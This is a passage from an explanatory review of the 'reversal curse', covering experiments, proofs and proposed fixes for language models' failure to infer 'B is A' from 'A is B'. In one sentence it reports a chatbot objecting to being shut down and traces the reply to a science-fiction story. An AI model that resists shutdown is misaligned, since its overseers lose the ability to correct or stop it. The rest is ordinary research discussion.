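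Reverse accuracy was close to zero, even for the easiest question, which listed all six attributes and asked only for a first name. The models had plainly stored the biographies, because forward accuracy averaged more than 96 per cent when the training text contained five reworded and reshuffled biographies of each person. Reverse accuracy stayed close to zero even then. Unfamiliarity with the task cannot explain the result either, because the models had trained on reverse questions about 50,000 other people.

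In some versions of the training text, Allen-Zhu and Li repeated the full name in every sentence, so a person's birth date often came before a later mention of the name. This made no difference to the scores, perhaps because a model could predict the repeated name from the first sentence without using the date. The scores rose only when at least one attribute came before the *first* mention of the name. The same pattern appeared with up to 5 million people, models about five times as large, and three network designs.

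Allen-Zhu and Li also tested GPT-4 in the summer of 2023 on novels by Jane Austen. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, it produced the next sentence 65.9 per cent of the time and the preceding one 0.8 per cent of the time. This gap is weak evidence about whether it has concepts, because a sentence in a novel doesn't imply the one before it, and reciting a text backwards doesn't involve inverting a relation such as *mother*. GPT-4 did better with the Bible, where it could work out a verse's number, subtract one, and recite the verse with the new number.

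*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence for models pretrained on ordinary text. It applies influence functions, a statistical method, to models with up to 52 billion parameters. An influence function estimates how much more likely a model would be to give an answer if a passage were added to its training text. Passages that mentioned the first President of the United States before George Washington strongly influenced the model to complete "The first President of the United States was" with his name, but passages that mentioned them in the opposite order had almost no influence.

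They found the same with translation. For a request to translate English into Mandarin, a passage of English sentences, each followed by its Mandarin version, had an influence of 0.116. When each Mandarin sentence came before its English version instead, the passage's influence fell to 0.030. Mandarin text with no English scored 0.020, so reversing the order removed nearly all the benefit of including the English.

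The finding is more surprising because the largest model otherwise linked texts at quite an abstract level. When a chatbot objected to being shut down, the passage that Grosse and colleagues found had most influenced its reply came from a science-fiction story about a ship's computer in a similar position, and it shared few words with the reply. A model can apparently connect two passages by their theme and still gain almost nothing from a fact whose two halves are in the wrong order. This suggests that reversal can fail even in models that do more than match words.

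Influence functions are estimates, however, and Grosse and colleagues acknowledge their limits. The method describes small changes around a model that has finished training, so it might miss a slower reorganisation through which a model learns to generalize across word orders. The study also covered only some of the parameters and a fraction of the training text. Even so, the agreement with Allen-Zhu and Li is impressive, because the two groups used quite different methods with different weaknesses. Allen-Zhu and Li used artificial biographies in which they controlled every sentence, while Grosse and colleagues studied models trained on real text that they could not control.

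### Reversing a fact in the prompt

The models can still work out that B is A when the prompt includes the statement that A is B. Berglund and colleagues tested this with the same invented celebrities and the same GPT-3 models, but without fine-tuning. They put the statement in the prompt in one order and asked for it in the other. All four model sizes scored 100 per cent in both directions, except that the smallest scored 96.67 per cent in one of them.

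That test was easy. The prompt contained three worked examples of the task, followed by a single statement with one name and one description. A model asked for the name could have copied the only new name in the prompt without understanding how it related to the description.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) ran a harder version of the test in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They fine-tuned one copy of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on the celebrity documents and gave another copy the whole set in its prompt. The documents always put the name before the description, and both copies then had to find the name that went with a description. An answer counted as correct if the model gave the right name a higher probability than three other celebrities' names. Because the prompt contained many names, the model could no longer succeed by copying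 the only one available.

The model was right almost every time with the documents in its prompt, and almost never after fine-tuning on them. Without the documents, the original model scored about 25 per cent, which is what guessing among four names would give. Fine-tuning therefore made the model worse than chance, which missing knowledge alone would not do. According to Lampinen and colleagues, the fine-tuned model always chose names it had learned to *produce* during training, whatever the description. Some celebrities had appeared in the training material in both orders, so the model had practised giving their names after a description. This habit explains part of the near-zero score. It may also help to explain the zeros for GPT-3, though comparing probabilities in that case revealed no hidden link either.

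These facts about celebrities can be reversed by changing only the word order. Lampinen and colleagues also tested reversals that need a different word, as those with *mother* do. They used 100 comparisons between made-up things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". The model had to choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and "glon are more dangerous than femp". Swapping only the names gives the wrong answer, an error that Jeon and colleagues call over-reversal. As before, putting the statements in the prompt helped more than fine-tuning on them, but the difference was smaller.

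Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the nonsense words were to blame, so they replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense in the earlier test. Performance when the facts were in the prompt dropped considerably. This is some evidence against the model having a general ability to reverse statements, since a thinker who sees that the step is valid should do equally well whether the person's name is Daphne Barrington or a string of unfamiliar syllables. However, the prompts were very long, and keeping track of hundreds of unfamiliar words may be a separate difficulty.

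Small models may fail to reverse a fact even when it is stated in a short prompt. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) describes an "in-context reversal curse" in models of the 2019 GPT-2 type. The prompt states a relation, such as "The son of Michael is John", followed by a question in the opposite direction. The test compares the probabilities the model assigns to the right name and a wrong one. An alternative design that condenses each sentence before processing the next reduced the bias towards the wrong name. The paper treats the problem as one that larger models no longer have. GPT-3's near-perfect scores fit that view, though the three worked examples it was given probably helped.

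Overall, there is good evidence that larger models can reverse a statement given in the prompt, though the results are more mixed than the scores of 100 per cent suggest. On accounts that tie having a concept to making inferences, this is the ability that matters, whether or not the model can recall who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is.

### Facts that belong to a larger body of knowledge

Fine-tuned models sometimes answer reversed questions correctly. Lampinen and colleagues also built a small invented world from 110 real categories of animals and objects, arranged in a hierarchy (for example, dogs are mammals, and mammals are warm-blooded). They replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense, so "dogs are a type of mammal" became "gruds are a type of abmes", and wrote 2,200 short encyclopedia-style articles about this world. After fine-tuning on the articles, Gemini answered reverse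 questions, such as whether abmes include gruds, correctly more often than chance. The wrong options were hard to rule out because each was true of something else in the same world.

Lampinen and colleagues' explanation makes this less of an exception than it looks. If a model learns that birds include eagles, and learns elsewhere that eagles have wings, it may arrive at "eagles are a type of bird" by associating wings with birds, not by logical inference from the original statement. The sentences about Daphne Barrington were isolated, so the model had no such association to use. Most facts that people care about belong to a larger body of knowledge, so tests on isolated facts probably make reversal look rarer than it is in ordinary use. But those tests are still better for finding out whether a model learns the reverse *from* the forward statement.

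In this invented world, too, Gemini did better with the articles in its prompt than after fine-tuning, although the prompt contained only an eighth of them. It also did better, by a smaller margin, on simple rewordings of the trained facts that kept the original order, so some of the weakness of fine-tuning has nothing to do with direction. On some questions, however, including those that required combining two statements, a smaller Gemini model did worse with the articles in its prompt than after fine-tuning.

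Lampinen and colleagues then used the success with prompts to fix the failure after training. They had a language model read the training documents in its prompt and write out what followed from them, including reversed versions of the statements, and added this text to the fine-tuning data. On the celebrity test, the resulting model did about as well as one with the documents in its prompt. The added text contained no new facts, only conclusions a model had already drawn from the documents, so fine-tuning only had to store them.

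### Which of these results still hold?

Most of the scores above come from old models. GPT-3 dates from 2020, Llama-1 and GPT-4 from 2023, and Gemini 1.5 Flash from 2024. The 33 per cent figure for celebrities' parents is especially likely to be out of date, because it depends on GPT-4's training data, its fine-tuning and the wording of one prompt. For the same reason, it doesn't describe language models in general.

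The findings of controlled training experiments will probably stay relevant longer, because they test what a training method teaches, and next-token prediction is still widely used. Two papers from 2026 support these findings. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* attributes the failure to word order in the training text, and reports evidence against the rival explanation that models do not understand inverse relations. When the training text gave facts in both orders, forward and reverse accuracy were almost the same. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry compared several training methods on four sets of reversal tests, and found that a model learns to give a name in answer to a reversed question only if its training makes it predict that name.

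This also suggests how a newer model could do well on real facts without having overcome the reversal curse. Berglund and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that very large training sets state many facts in both orders, which would hide the problem except for facts that people seldom write about. Calderon and colleagues report that GPT-5, from 2025, still did worse in reverse, recalling 82.9 per cent of the facts they tested when asked forwards and 74 per cent when asked in reverse. The gap is much narrower than GPT-4's, but their facts came from Wikipedia and did not have to pass GPT-4's forward test first, so the two results don't show how much of the improvement is due to the model.

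## Why does training in one direction not teach the other?

Imagine 1,000 people, each equally likely to be the subject of some description. The description has a probability of 0.9 given the name A, and of 0.0001 given each of the other 999 names. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability, tells a coherent reasoner how confident to be in A once she has read the description:

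P(A | description) = (0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 999 × 0.001 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.90

Her probability for A rises from one in a thousand to about 90 per cent. She needs no further evidence, because the answer to the reverse question follows from what she knew about the forward one. But when the GPT-3 models that Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned were given a description, they assigned the right name no more probability than a random wrong one.

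Those models may still be coherent. The calculation assumes that both word orders express the same fact, but a language model assigns probabilities to strings of text, not to facts. "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" is one string, and the sentence that starts with the film is another. A model can give the first a high probability and the second a very low one without breaking any law of probability, as could a model that had learned a language in which names always come first.

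When people write a fact in one order, it is more likely to appear in the other order too. Berglund and colleagues describe the models' failure to apply this pattern to new facts as a failure of *meta-learning*, or learning how to learn.

A tester could recover the answer from the forward probabilities by putting each of the 1,000 names before the description, recording the probability the model assigns to the description each time, and applying Bayes' rule. But a model that answers immediately doesn't do this search. It assigns probabilities to the next token given the description, and those probabilities depend on how training changed its parameters.

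### What a training step changes

When a model trains on the sentence "A is B", the training procedure computes a *loss*, a number that is high when the model finds the text surprising. For this sentence the loss is

−log p(A) − log p(is | A) − log p(B | A is)

Lowering the first term makes A more likely at the start of a text, whatever comes next, and lowering the last makes B more likely after "A is". No term contains the probability of A given B. *Gradient descent*, the usual training procedure, shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. A parameter that matters only for getting from B to A has no effect on this loss, so it doesn't change. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* also explains the failure this way, saying that training raises p(b|a) but doesn't guarantee that p(a|b) rises.

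Berglund and colleagues suggest that a training step on "A is B" may alter the model's representation of A so that it carries information about B. They call the step "myopic" because it depends only on how well the model predicts B now, not on a later need to predict A. It may therefore leave the representation of B unchanged, even though it would make sense to alter that too.

If earlier training had led a model to store facts symmetrically, the same parameters would serve both directions, and a training step on "A is B" would also improve "B is A". The form of the loss therefore explains why nothing guarantees that the model learns the reverse, but whether it fails to do so also depends on how it stores facts.

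Research on factual recall suggests that models may store facts in a form that works in only one direction. According to Mor Geva and colleagues, whose work Berglund and colleagues summarise, transformers hold facts as directed key-value pairs in their *feed-forward layers*, which process each token's representation separately. The key is a pattern that the layer responds to, and the value is what the layer then contributes to the prediction. For example, the key might be a representation of Tom Cruise together with the request for his mother, and the value something that makes "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" more likely. Similarly, a printed phone book makes it quick to find a number from a name, but finding a name from a number means reading the whole book.

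Kevin Meng and colleagues changed individual facts in a model by editing its weights directly, and Berglund and colleagues report that these edits worked in only one direction. If the model used the same stored fact to answer questions in both directions, changing that fact should change both answers. But an edit might add a new forward link and leave the original stored fact intact, in which case the old reverse answer would survive even if both directions had relied on the same fact. Berglund and colleagues reasonably call this research circumstantial evidence.

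### Proofs about very small models

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, turned the gradient explanation into theorems. Their simplest model reads one token, x, and scores each possible next token, y, as

score(y | x) = xᵀΘy

where x and y are lists of numbers that represent the tokens, and Θ is a table of weights. If each token has its own row and column in the table, the score of y after x is a single entry, Θ_xy, and the score of x after y is a different entry, Θ_yx. Training on x followed by y raises Θ_xy and leaves Θ_yx alone.

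The theorem covers the case where the tokens' representations are random and, because they have very many dimensions, nearly perpendicular. The loss on the trained order can then become arbitrarily low while the loss on the reverse order stays high. This holds even though the model sees all the other pairs in both orders and so has plenty of examples of reversal to learn from.

Zhu and colleagues also studied a transformer with one layer, trained on three-token sentences such as "A → B" and "B ← A", where the arrows stand for a relation and its inverse. They assumed that each entity is a single token and that the relevant weights start at zero, so with a vocabulary of M tokens, every answer starts with probability 1/M. They proved that training pushes the probability of the trained answer towards 1, while the probability of the untrained reverse answer never rises above 1/M.

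That proof is weaker evidence about real language models than it may seem, because the one-layer model's prediction depends only on the entity, not the relation. The model gives the same probabilities after "B →" as after "B ←", so it cannot represent the difference between *mother of* and *child of* and could not have learned a rule connecting them.

Experiments on larger models fill part of this gap. Zhu and colleagues trained a 24-layer GPT-2-style network on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in one order. The network did no better on the missing direction of those 60 pairs than a uniform guess over its 800-token vocabulary. Coda-Forno and colleagues used a richer artificial world, with 1,000 entities and 20 relations, and gave the model both directions of all but 200 facts. With next-token training, accuracy on the missing directions was still close to zero.

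Zhu and colleagues used the same mathematics to prove that a one-layer model that learns "A → B" and "B → C" from separate sentences will not go directly from A to C, although it can get there by writing out the intermediate step. This failure doesn't involve inverses, so the concept of an inverse is less likely to be the problem. The models fail more generally to draw conclusions from information stored in their weights.

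One could try to force symmetry with a loss that always rewards both orders, but Zhu and colleagues warn that this could cause over-reversal, where a model trained on "John is tall" learns to write "tall is John".

A later proof, in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026), builds more into the model from the start. The proof represents the reverse relation as the exact negative of the forward one, which is something like building in the fact that *husband* and *wife* are opposites. It also fixes the model's attention to give equal weight to the entity and the relation. In such a model, gradient descent tends towards the weights that fit the training data with the smallest *nuclear norm*, roughly a measure of how many separate patterns a table contains and how strong they are.

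Ma and colleagues proved that if this model trains only on forward facts, and the smallest-norm solution is unique, it gives the right answer to a reverse question the same score as every other candidate person. They describe the weights that would lead from each B back to its A as zero. So, at least in a model this small, a ready-made representation of the inverse relation is not enough, because forward training creates no link from B back to A.

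### Training on reversed text

The obvious remedy is to train the model to predict A from B. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues did this in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) by using every text twice, once as written and once backwards. The most successful versions kept the words within names or short stretches of text in their original order. For example, if names are kept intact, "Cruise was born in Syracuse to Mary Lee Pfeiffer" becomes "Mary Lee Pfeiffer to Syracuse in born was Cruise".

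Researchers fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on invented celebrities whose names always came before their descriptions. When given a description and asked for the name, the model scored 0 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. Adding reversed copies of the training text raised the score to 89.7 per cent when the copies kept names whole, and to 99.0 per cent when they kept random stretches of up to 25 tokens whole. For facts that put the description first, the model had to produce a long description from the name. Keeping names whole raised that score only from 4 to 6 per cent, while keeping random stretches whole raised it to 70 per cent.

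The gains were much smaller in pretraining. Golovneva and colleagues pretrained models with 1.4 billion parameters and asked them to name a celebrity given the parent. With ten tries per question, the ordinary model succeeded on 3.9 per cent of questions, and a model that had spent half its training on reversed text succeeded on 10.4 per cent. Both scores are low because the models were small, but the improvement shows that training on reversed text has some effect on real facts.

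This remedy in effect trains the model on the reverse, because the training data now includes the step from Pfeiffer to Cruise. The model still has to apply what it learns from backward text to ordinary English, which is a real but limited generalization.

Another of their tests, which used the invented biographies of Allen-Zhu and Li, shows how narrowly the models learn. When the models were given all six of a person's attributes, reverse training with names kept whole raised their success at naming the person from 0 to 99 per cent. When they were given only the birth date, they still scored 0. In a reversed biography, the name comes after all the attributes, so the model was trained to predict it from the whole set and not from the date alone.

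### Filling in blanks

Another group of remedies leaves the text in order and changes what the model must predict. In blank-filling, the training procedure hides part of a sentence, and the model fills it in from the words on both sides. If the sentence is "A is B", the model may have to recover A from "___ is B".

*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* tests the effect of the training task with GLM, a family of models that can train on either blank-filling or next-token prediction. After blank-filling on the invented celebrities, two GLM models found the name from the description 88 and 74 per cent of the time. After next-token training on the same sentences, both scored zero. This is strong evidence that the training task matters, since the models and facts were the same. The paper also describes a way to adapt Llama models to blank-filling, which raised their scores from 0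 to 68 and 72 per cent.

Other results in the paper are weaker. For facts stated with the description first, the adapted method made the right description more probable but did not significantly increase the number of exact answers. On school mathematics problems where the solver must find an input from the result, accuracy rose from 5.3 to 6.5 per cent.

Training in one direction can still help the other when a model already knows much of the material. In a small translation test, a Llama model scored 51 per cent on 100 English-to-Chinese phrases before any fine-tuning. Ordinary next-token training on the same phrases from Chinese to English raised this to 63 per cent, and the blank-filling method raised it to 69 per cent. The improvement may have come partly from getting used to the format.

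Models trained to fill in blanks can answer reversed questions largely because the training gives them practice at the reverse. Coda-Forno and colleagues tested this by hiding other parts of each sentence but never the name that the reverse question would ask for. On the invented celebrities, a blank-filling model had scored 86.4 per cent, and a left-to-right model trained with a blanked copy of each sentence before the full one had scored 45.0 per cent. Without practice at recovering the name, both fell to zero, and the same happened on two other sets of facts.

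Learning to fill in "___ is B" does not completely teach a model to fill in "B is ___", because the blank is in a different place. Jeon and colleagues studied this problem in *masked diffusion models*, which start from a text made entirely of blanks and fill them in over several rounds. They argue that learning from words on both sides, the usual explanation for these models' better reversal scores, accounts for why a model can recover A when B is to its right, but not why it can still do so when B is to its left.

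Their answer separates what a model stores from how it finds it. In a one-layer model, the support that B gives to A as the missing word is the product of two numbers:

support = α × Y_AB

Y_AB is the strength of the stored link from B to A, and α is how strongly the blank attends to B. In many modern models, position affects only the attention. A training step on "___ is B" therefore strengthens a link that the model can also use to complete "B is ___", provided the blank attends strongly enough to B in both sentences.

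Jeon and colleagues proved that the relevant attention scores are positively correlated between the two arrangements, but the proof assumes a statistical property of the model's internal vectors that they do not claim holds for practical models. They also proved that strengthening the shared link lowers the loss on the reverse question, at least for small steps. This second result doesn't cover how the same training step affects attention.

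The experiments support this account. Jeon and colleagues trained one-layer models on pairs such as "d" and "D", separated or surrounded by filler, always with the small letter first. When tested in the reverse order, the masked diffusion model recovered the small letter 34 to 56 per cent of the time, depending on sequence length, while a left-to-right model scored zero. The scores also changed as predicted when the researchers altered how the model represents position. On sequences of ten tokens, reverse accuracy fell from 43 to 12 per cent with a method that mixes position into the stored content, and rose to 99.8 per cent with one that adds only a fixed adjustment for distance to the attention scores.

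These models generalize to a new position, but this falls well short of understanding inverses. The paired letters have no particular relation, so a model could pass by treating every association as reversible. Such a model would presumably also reverse "Fido is a dog". Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not explain how a model learns what an inverse relation means, or when not to reverse a statement. They found similar signs of generalization in LLaDA, a large masked diffusion model. As it trained on parent-child facts in one order, the probability of the right answer in the reverse order rose steadily, though it stayed below the probability in the trained order.

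### The identity bridge

Ma and colleagues claim that a model can learn the reverse direction without reversed training data. They add sentences that seem to convey nothing, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", and call them an *identity bridge*. They prove that in their one-layer model, adding such a sentence for every person is enough to give the correct reverse answer the highest score.

A simplified case with one couple shows why. The table below gives the weight that leads from each name the model reads to each name it might produce:

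| | Reads "Alice" | Reads "Bob" |
|---|---|---|
| **Produces "Alice"** | 1 (identity) | ? (reverse) |
| **Produces "Bob"** | 1 (forward) | 1 (identity) |

If the training data contain only the forward fact, only the bottom-left weight has to be 1. The table with the smallest nuclear norm then has zeros everywhere else, including in the reverse cell. The identity sentences require two more weights to be 1. If the reverse weight stays at 0, the nuclear norm is √5, or about 2.24, but if it is 1, the norm is only 2, because the two columns are now the same. A preference for simple weights therefore fills in the reverse link. (Alice and Bob now score equally when the model reads "Bob", and the word "wife" has to tip the balance towards Alice.)

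This small model generalizes when it produces the reverse, since no training sentence goes from Bob to Alice. The result also shows that left-to-right training does not rule out reversal in principle. But the proof relies on representing *wife* as the negative of *husband*, which a real model would have to learn.

Ma and colleagues then tried the method on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, using 100 invented married couples. Training on forward facts alone left reverse accuracy at zero. Adding "The name of Alice is Alice" did not help, and the model often learned to copy, answering that the wife of Bob is Bob. Reverse accuracy rose to about 50 per cent when the training data instead included sentences like "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", along with six copies of each forward fact.

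Whether this counts as generalization is debatable. The model never sees Bob's name followed by Alice's, so to answer correctly it has to connect "Alice's husband" with "Bob", a step that reverse training does not require. But the added sentence trains the model to answer "Alice" to a question about a wife, and every couple in the test has such a sentence. A stricter test would leave some couples out of the added sentences and check whether the model could still reverse their marriages.

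The method's accuracy also depends on which names are used, which should not matter to anyone who understands that a husband's wife is the person he is married to. Accuracy was close to 100 per cent when the names were single-token numbers such as "34", but only 10 per cent when they were three tokens long, like "Catalina".

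## Do both directions of a fact draw on one internal representation?

A programmer who wants a database to answer both questions about Tom Cruise and his mother can store the fact once, in a table that users can search by either column. Or she can keep two lists, one ordered by child and the other by parent. Both designs give users the same answers unless someone corrects a name in one list and forgets the other, which would make the lists disagree.

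A language model that answers both the forward and the reverse question correctly may use one internal state for both, or it may have a separate entry for each direction. Two separate entries could produce both answers without anything inside the model connecting them.

### The binding problem

Someone who sees a red square next to a blue circle doesn't confuse the scene with a blue square next to a red circle, although both contain the same colours and shapes. In cognitive science, the *binding problem* is the question of how a brain or network keeps track of what belongs with what. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Boshi Wang and Huan Sun propose that transformers fail to reverse facts because they are bad at binding, and suggest two causes of this weakness.

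One proposed cause of reversal failures is *inconsistency*. When a model reads "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is", it builds a representation of Pfeiffer from the tokens of her name. When it reads "Tom Cruise's mother is", it has to reach a state that makes her name the likely continuation. Next-token training rewards that state for producing the right words, whether or not it resembles the one the model forms from her name. So what the model learns about Pfeiffer as an answer may not affect how it handles questions about her, as if she were two different people.

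The other cause is *entanglement*, which means that learning about one entity disturbs what the model has learned about others. Let r_i be the representation that the model computes for entity i, and let J_i be a table showing how r_i responds to a small change in each parameter. In simplified notation, a training step on a fact about entity j changes the representation of i by approximately

Δr_i ≈ −η · J_i J_jᵀ · ∂L/∂r_j

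where η is the size of the step and ∂L/∂r_j shows how the loss L depends on the representation of j. The product J_i J_jᵀ measures how far the two representations depend on the same parameters. If each entity's representation is its own separate list of numbers, the product is zero for any two entities, and a lesson about Tom Cruise leaves Tom Hanks unchanged. If the model computes both men's representations from the tokens of their names using the same layers, the product is usually not zero, and a lesson about one also shifts the other. Networks need some sharing of this kind to generalize at all, so the problem is interference between facts that have nothing to do with each other.

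### One embedding per entity

To test these ideas, Wang and Sun gave each entity its own *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents an item inside a network. Transformers then learned to reverse facts that they had seen in only one direction. Their mean reciprocal rank was between 0.810 and 0.975. This measure ranks the candidate answers to each question by the model's scores, divides 1 by the position of the right answer, and averages the results over all questions. First place counts as 1, second place as 1/2, and third place as 1/3. Because a right answer below first place counts as at most 1/2, a score of 0.81 means that the model put the right answer first on between 62 and 81 per cent of the questions.

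When the entities instead had two-token names, reverse accuracy fell to 0.0 per cent. The model now had to build a representation from the two tokens when reading a name, and produce them one after another when answering with it. This fits the results of Ma and colleagues, whose identity bridge worked almost perfectly for single-token names but poorly for three-token names.

But a single token per entity is not always enough. Coda-Forno and colleagues also used single tokens in their artificial world of 1,000 entities, and reverse accuracy stayed near zero after next-token training. This may be because many networks represent a token with one list of numbers when reading it and another when producing it, and training on "A is B" mainly trains the list for reading A and the list for producing B. The two studies differ in other ways too, so this explanation is only a guess.

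Wang and Sun then redesigned the model to address both causes. They based it on the *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA), in which a network predicts an internal representation of the missing item instead of its words. The model uses the same representation of "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" as input when she is the subject of a question and as the prediction target when she is the answer. To reduce entanglement, Wang and Sun added *memory layers*, which are large tables of parameters from which each input uses only a few rows. Entities that use different rows share fewer parameters, which should bring J_i J_jᵀ closer to zero.

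They describe the result as the first model to overcome the reversal curse without specially prepared training data or a network that reads in both directions. They also report that models with this skill could combine many facts from their weights to solve large arithmetic problems, and did better than leading language models that had the facts in the prompt and could reason at length. But the success is fragile. In one comparison, the redesigned model's score fell from 0.864 to 0.230 as the network became deeper, possibly because extra layers give entities more ways to interfere with one another.

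The design's makers also specified in advance which stretches of text name an entity, something an ordinary language model has to work out for itself. This is hard in real text, where "Mary Lee Pfeiffer", "his mother" and "she" may all refer to the same woman. According to *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025), models tend to represent the mentions of an entity as a cluster if its name varies little, but tend to confuse entities whose names vary a lot.

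The redesign supports the view that a consistent representation of each entity makes reversal easier to learn. It is weaker evidence about why commercial models fail, because those models learn from ordinary text, in which entities are not marked.

### Inside models that pass the test

Coda-Forno and colleagues instead examined models that had learned to reverse facts. They write a fact as A > B, where A is the *source*, B is the *target* and > is the relation, and its reverse as B < A. Most facts in the training data appeared in both directions, so a model could learn that the relation was reversible. For the test facts, the model saw only A > B and then had to complete "B <".

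They compared next-token prediction, blank-filling, and a method that trains a left-to-right model on a blanked copy of a sentence followed by the full sentence. For example, the model is given "___ > B, A > B", and the training counts only its predictions for the full sentence. B already appears in the blanked copy when the model predicts A, so the model is trained to predict A from B while still reading from left to right.

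Next-token prediction failed almost completely. The table gives the reverse accuracy of the other two methods and the effect of changing the training so that it never hid the source.

| Test facts | Blank-filling | Blanked copy first | Source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial world of 1,000 entities | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons between nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

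The researchers trained small networks from scratch for the artificial world. For the other tests, they used BERT-Large, an older blank-filling model with 340 million parameters, and Gemma 3, a left-to-right model from Google with 4 billion. In those two rows, differences between the methods may therefore come partly from differences between the models.

In the artificial world, blank-filling worked reliably when training hid both the source and the target, but not when it hid only the source, so the model needed practice at producing both. The researchers then trained a blank-filling model with A or the relation sometimes hidden but B always visible. It scored 0 per cent on the *forward* question, a result they call a *prediction bias*. This complicates the explanation of the zeros in the table, because a model that has had no practice at producing a name in a certain role might fail to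 give it even if some link to that name exists.

The successful models had learned more than that A and B go together. A model that ignored the direction of the relation would learn "femp are more dangerous than glon" and then complete "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp". The successful models made this kind of error 0 per cent of the time. Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge that, based on their behaviour, the blank-filling models could be credited with real generalization. They call the question of whether the two directions are stored separately an "implementation debate".

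To investigate the implementation, they recorded activity in the feed-forward layers, which earlier research had described as key-value stores. They took their readings at the point where the model is about to give its answer, and compared the states by cosine distance:

distance(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The distance is 0 if two vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are perpendicular. Across 20 facts, the average distance between the states for "A >" and "B <" was large under both training methods. In the blank-filling model, the state for the reverse of a fact was about as far from the original as the state for an unrelated fact.

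Two states can be far apart and still have a regular connection. For example, adding one fixed list of numbers to the state for any forward fact might give the state for its reverse. To look for such a connection, Coda-Forno and colleagues subtracted the reverse state from the forward state of each fact. They then trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier, to distinguish these differences from the differences between a fact and some other fact. Guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time. In the model trained with blanked copies, the probe could not distinguish a fact's reversal from an unrelated fact or a fact with the same relation. In the blank-filling model, it mainly confused reversals with other facts about the same source.

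They conclude that the models behave as if they store the two directions as separate entries. They also say that blank-filling organises facts more strongly by entity, but their distance measurements suggest the reverse, since facts about the same source lay closer together in the model trained with blanked copies. The two measurements may reflect different things, so neither is strong evidence alone.

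The theory of Jeon and colleagues gives some independent support for separate entries. In their one-layer model, the stored link from B to A works in either word order, but going from A to B requires a different link. Random blanking trains both links because it sometimes hides A and sometimes hides B. This follows from the model's simple design, and a deeper network could work differently.

### What the distances leave open

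The main weakness of the distance measurements is that they compare the model's states at the end of each prompt, when it is preparing to output different words, "Mary" after "Tom Cruise's mother is" and "Tom" after "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is". The states should differ there even if the model looked up both answers in the same record.

The two states could share a part that hardly affects the distance between them. Suppose each state is the sum of a part f for the fact, which is the same for both questions, and a part for the coming answer, which is a for one question and b for the other. If f, a and b are perpendicular to one another, and a and b are each five times as long as f, the cosine distance between the two states is 1 − 1/26, or about 0.96, compared with 1 for unrelated facts. Such a small difference would be easy to miss in an average over only 20 facts.

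The probe has a different blind spot, because subtracting one state from the other removes whatever they share:

(f + a) − (f + b) = a − b

When the probe compares different facts, the fact parts do not cancel, but they point in a different direction for each pair. A linear probe relies on a direction that is consistent across pairs, so it could fail even if every fact had a shared part. Coda-Forno and colleagues note a further limit, that a linear probe cannot rule out a more complicated but still systematic mapping from each fact to its reverse.

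*Slot Machines* (2026), a study of how models keep track of several characters in a prompt, gives evidence that models store the same kind of information in forms that look unrelated. On the tokens that describe a character, the tested model stores information about that character in one "slot". It then copies the information into a second slot on the next character's tokens, where it helps the model answer questions such as who came after Alice. The two slots are largely perpendicular, so a simple comparison could miss that they hold the same information. These facts are in the prompt rather than the weights, but the result shows that internal states can be far apart and still have the same content.

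The measurements could also miss a shared representation that forms earlier in the text. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared states in many layers, but only at the point of the answer. They did not compare the model's representation of Pfeiffer when it reads her name with its representation of her when it is about to produce her name, which is the comparison needed to test Wang and Sun's idea of inconsistency. They also used models that are small by current standards. Their results count against a strong shared representation at the point of the answer, but they cannot establish that the two directions have nothing in common.

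Separate entries would not show that a model lacks concepts, either. On the theory of mental files, a person who knows both Tom Cruise and his mother has a file on each, with "mother: Mary Lee Pfeiffer" in his and "son: Tom Cruise" in hers. These are two entries for one fact. It would be odd if the person replaced the mother's name in Cruise's file and saw no reason to look at Pfeiffer's. For the question of concepts, the number of entries matters less than whether a change to one leads to a change in the other.

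A system can even pass a reversal test without storing the reverse fact in its weights at all. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, borrow their title from experiments on rats. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored its food and water, but when they later returned hungry or thirsty, they ran to the right place. The paper argues that language models mostly fail to learn in this way, because training stores what the current task needs and not what a later task might need. The remedy it tests is a memory that puts the relevant training examples back into the prompt, and this improved performance on reversals. One stored sentence, such as "Plato taught Aristotle", can then serve both questions, but the model reads the answer from it instead of recalling it. (The researchers arranged for the memory to find the right examples, which a real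 system would have to do for itself.)

Passing a reversal test does not show that a model has a unified representation, because it could also pass with two unconnected entries or by looking up the original text.

### Changing one direction and testing the other

Better evidence would come from editing a fact inside a model in one direction and then asking about it in the other. If the reverse answer changes to match, while answers about unrelated facts stay the same, the two directions probably depend on something they share. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*.

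The models were ordinary left-to-right transformers with 206 million parameters, trained on facts about 1,000 invented families of ten people each. The training text gave all 36 family relations for half of the families, but for the other half it left out who anyone's father or mother was. For example, it could include the fact that Tracy Lance Smith's son is Cory Lance Smith, but not who Cory's parents were. The test was to name the missing fathers and mothers.

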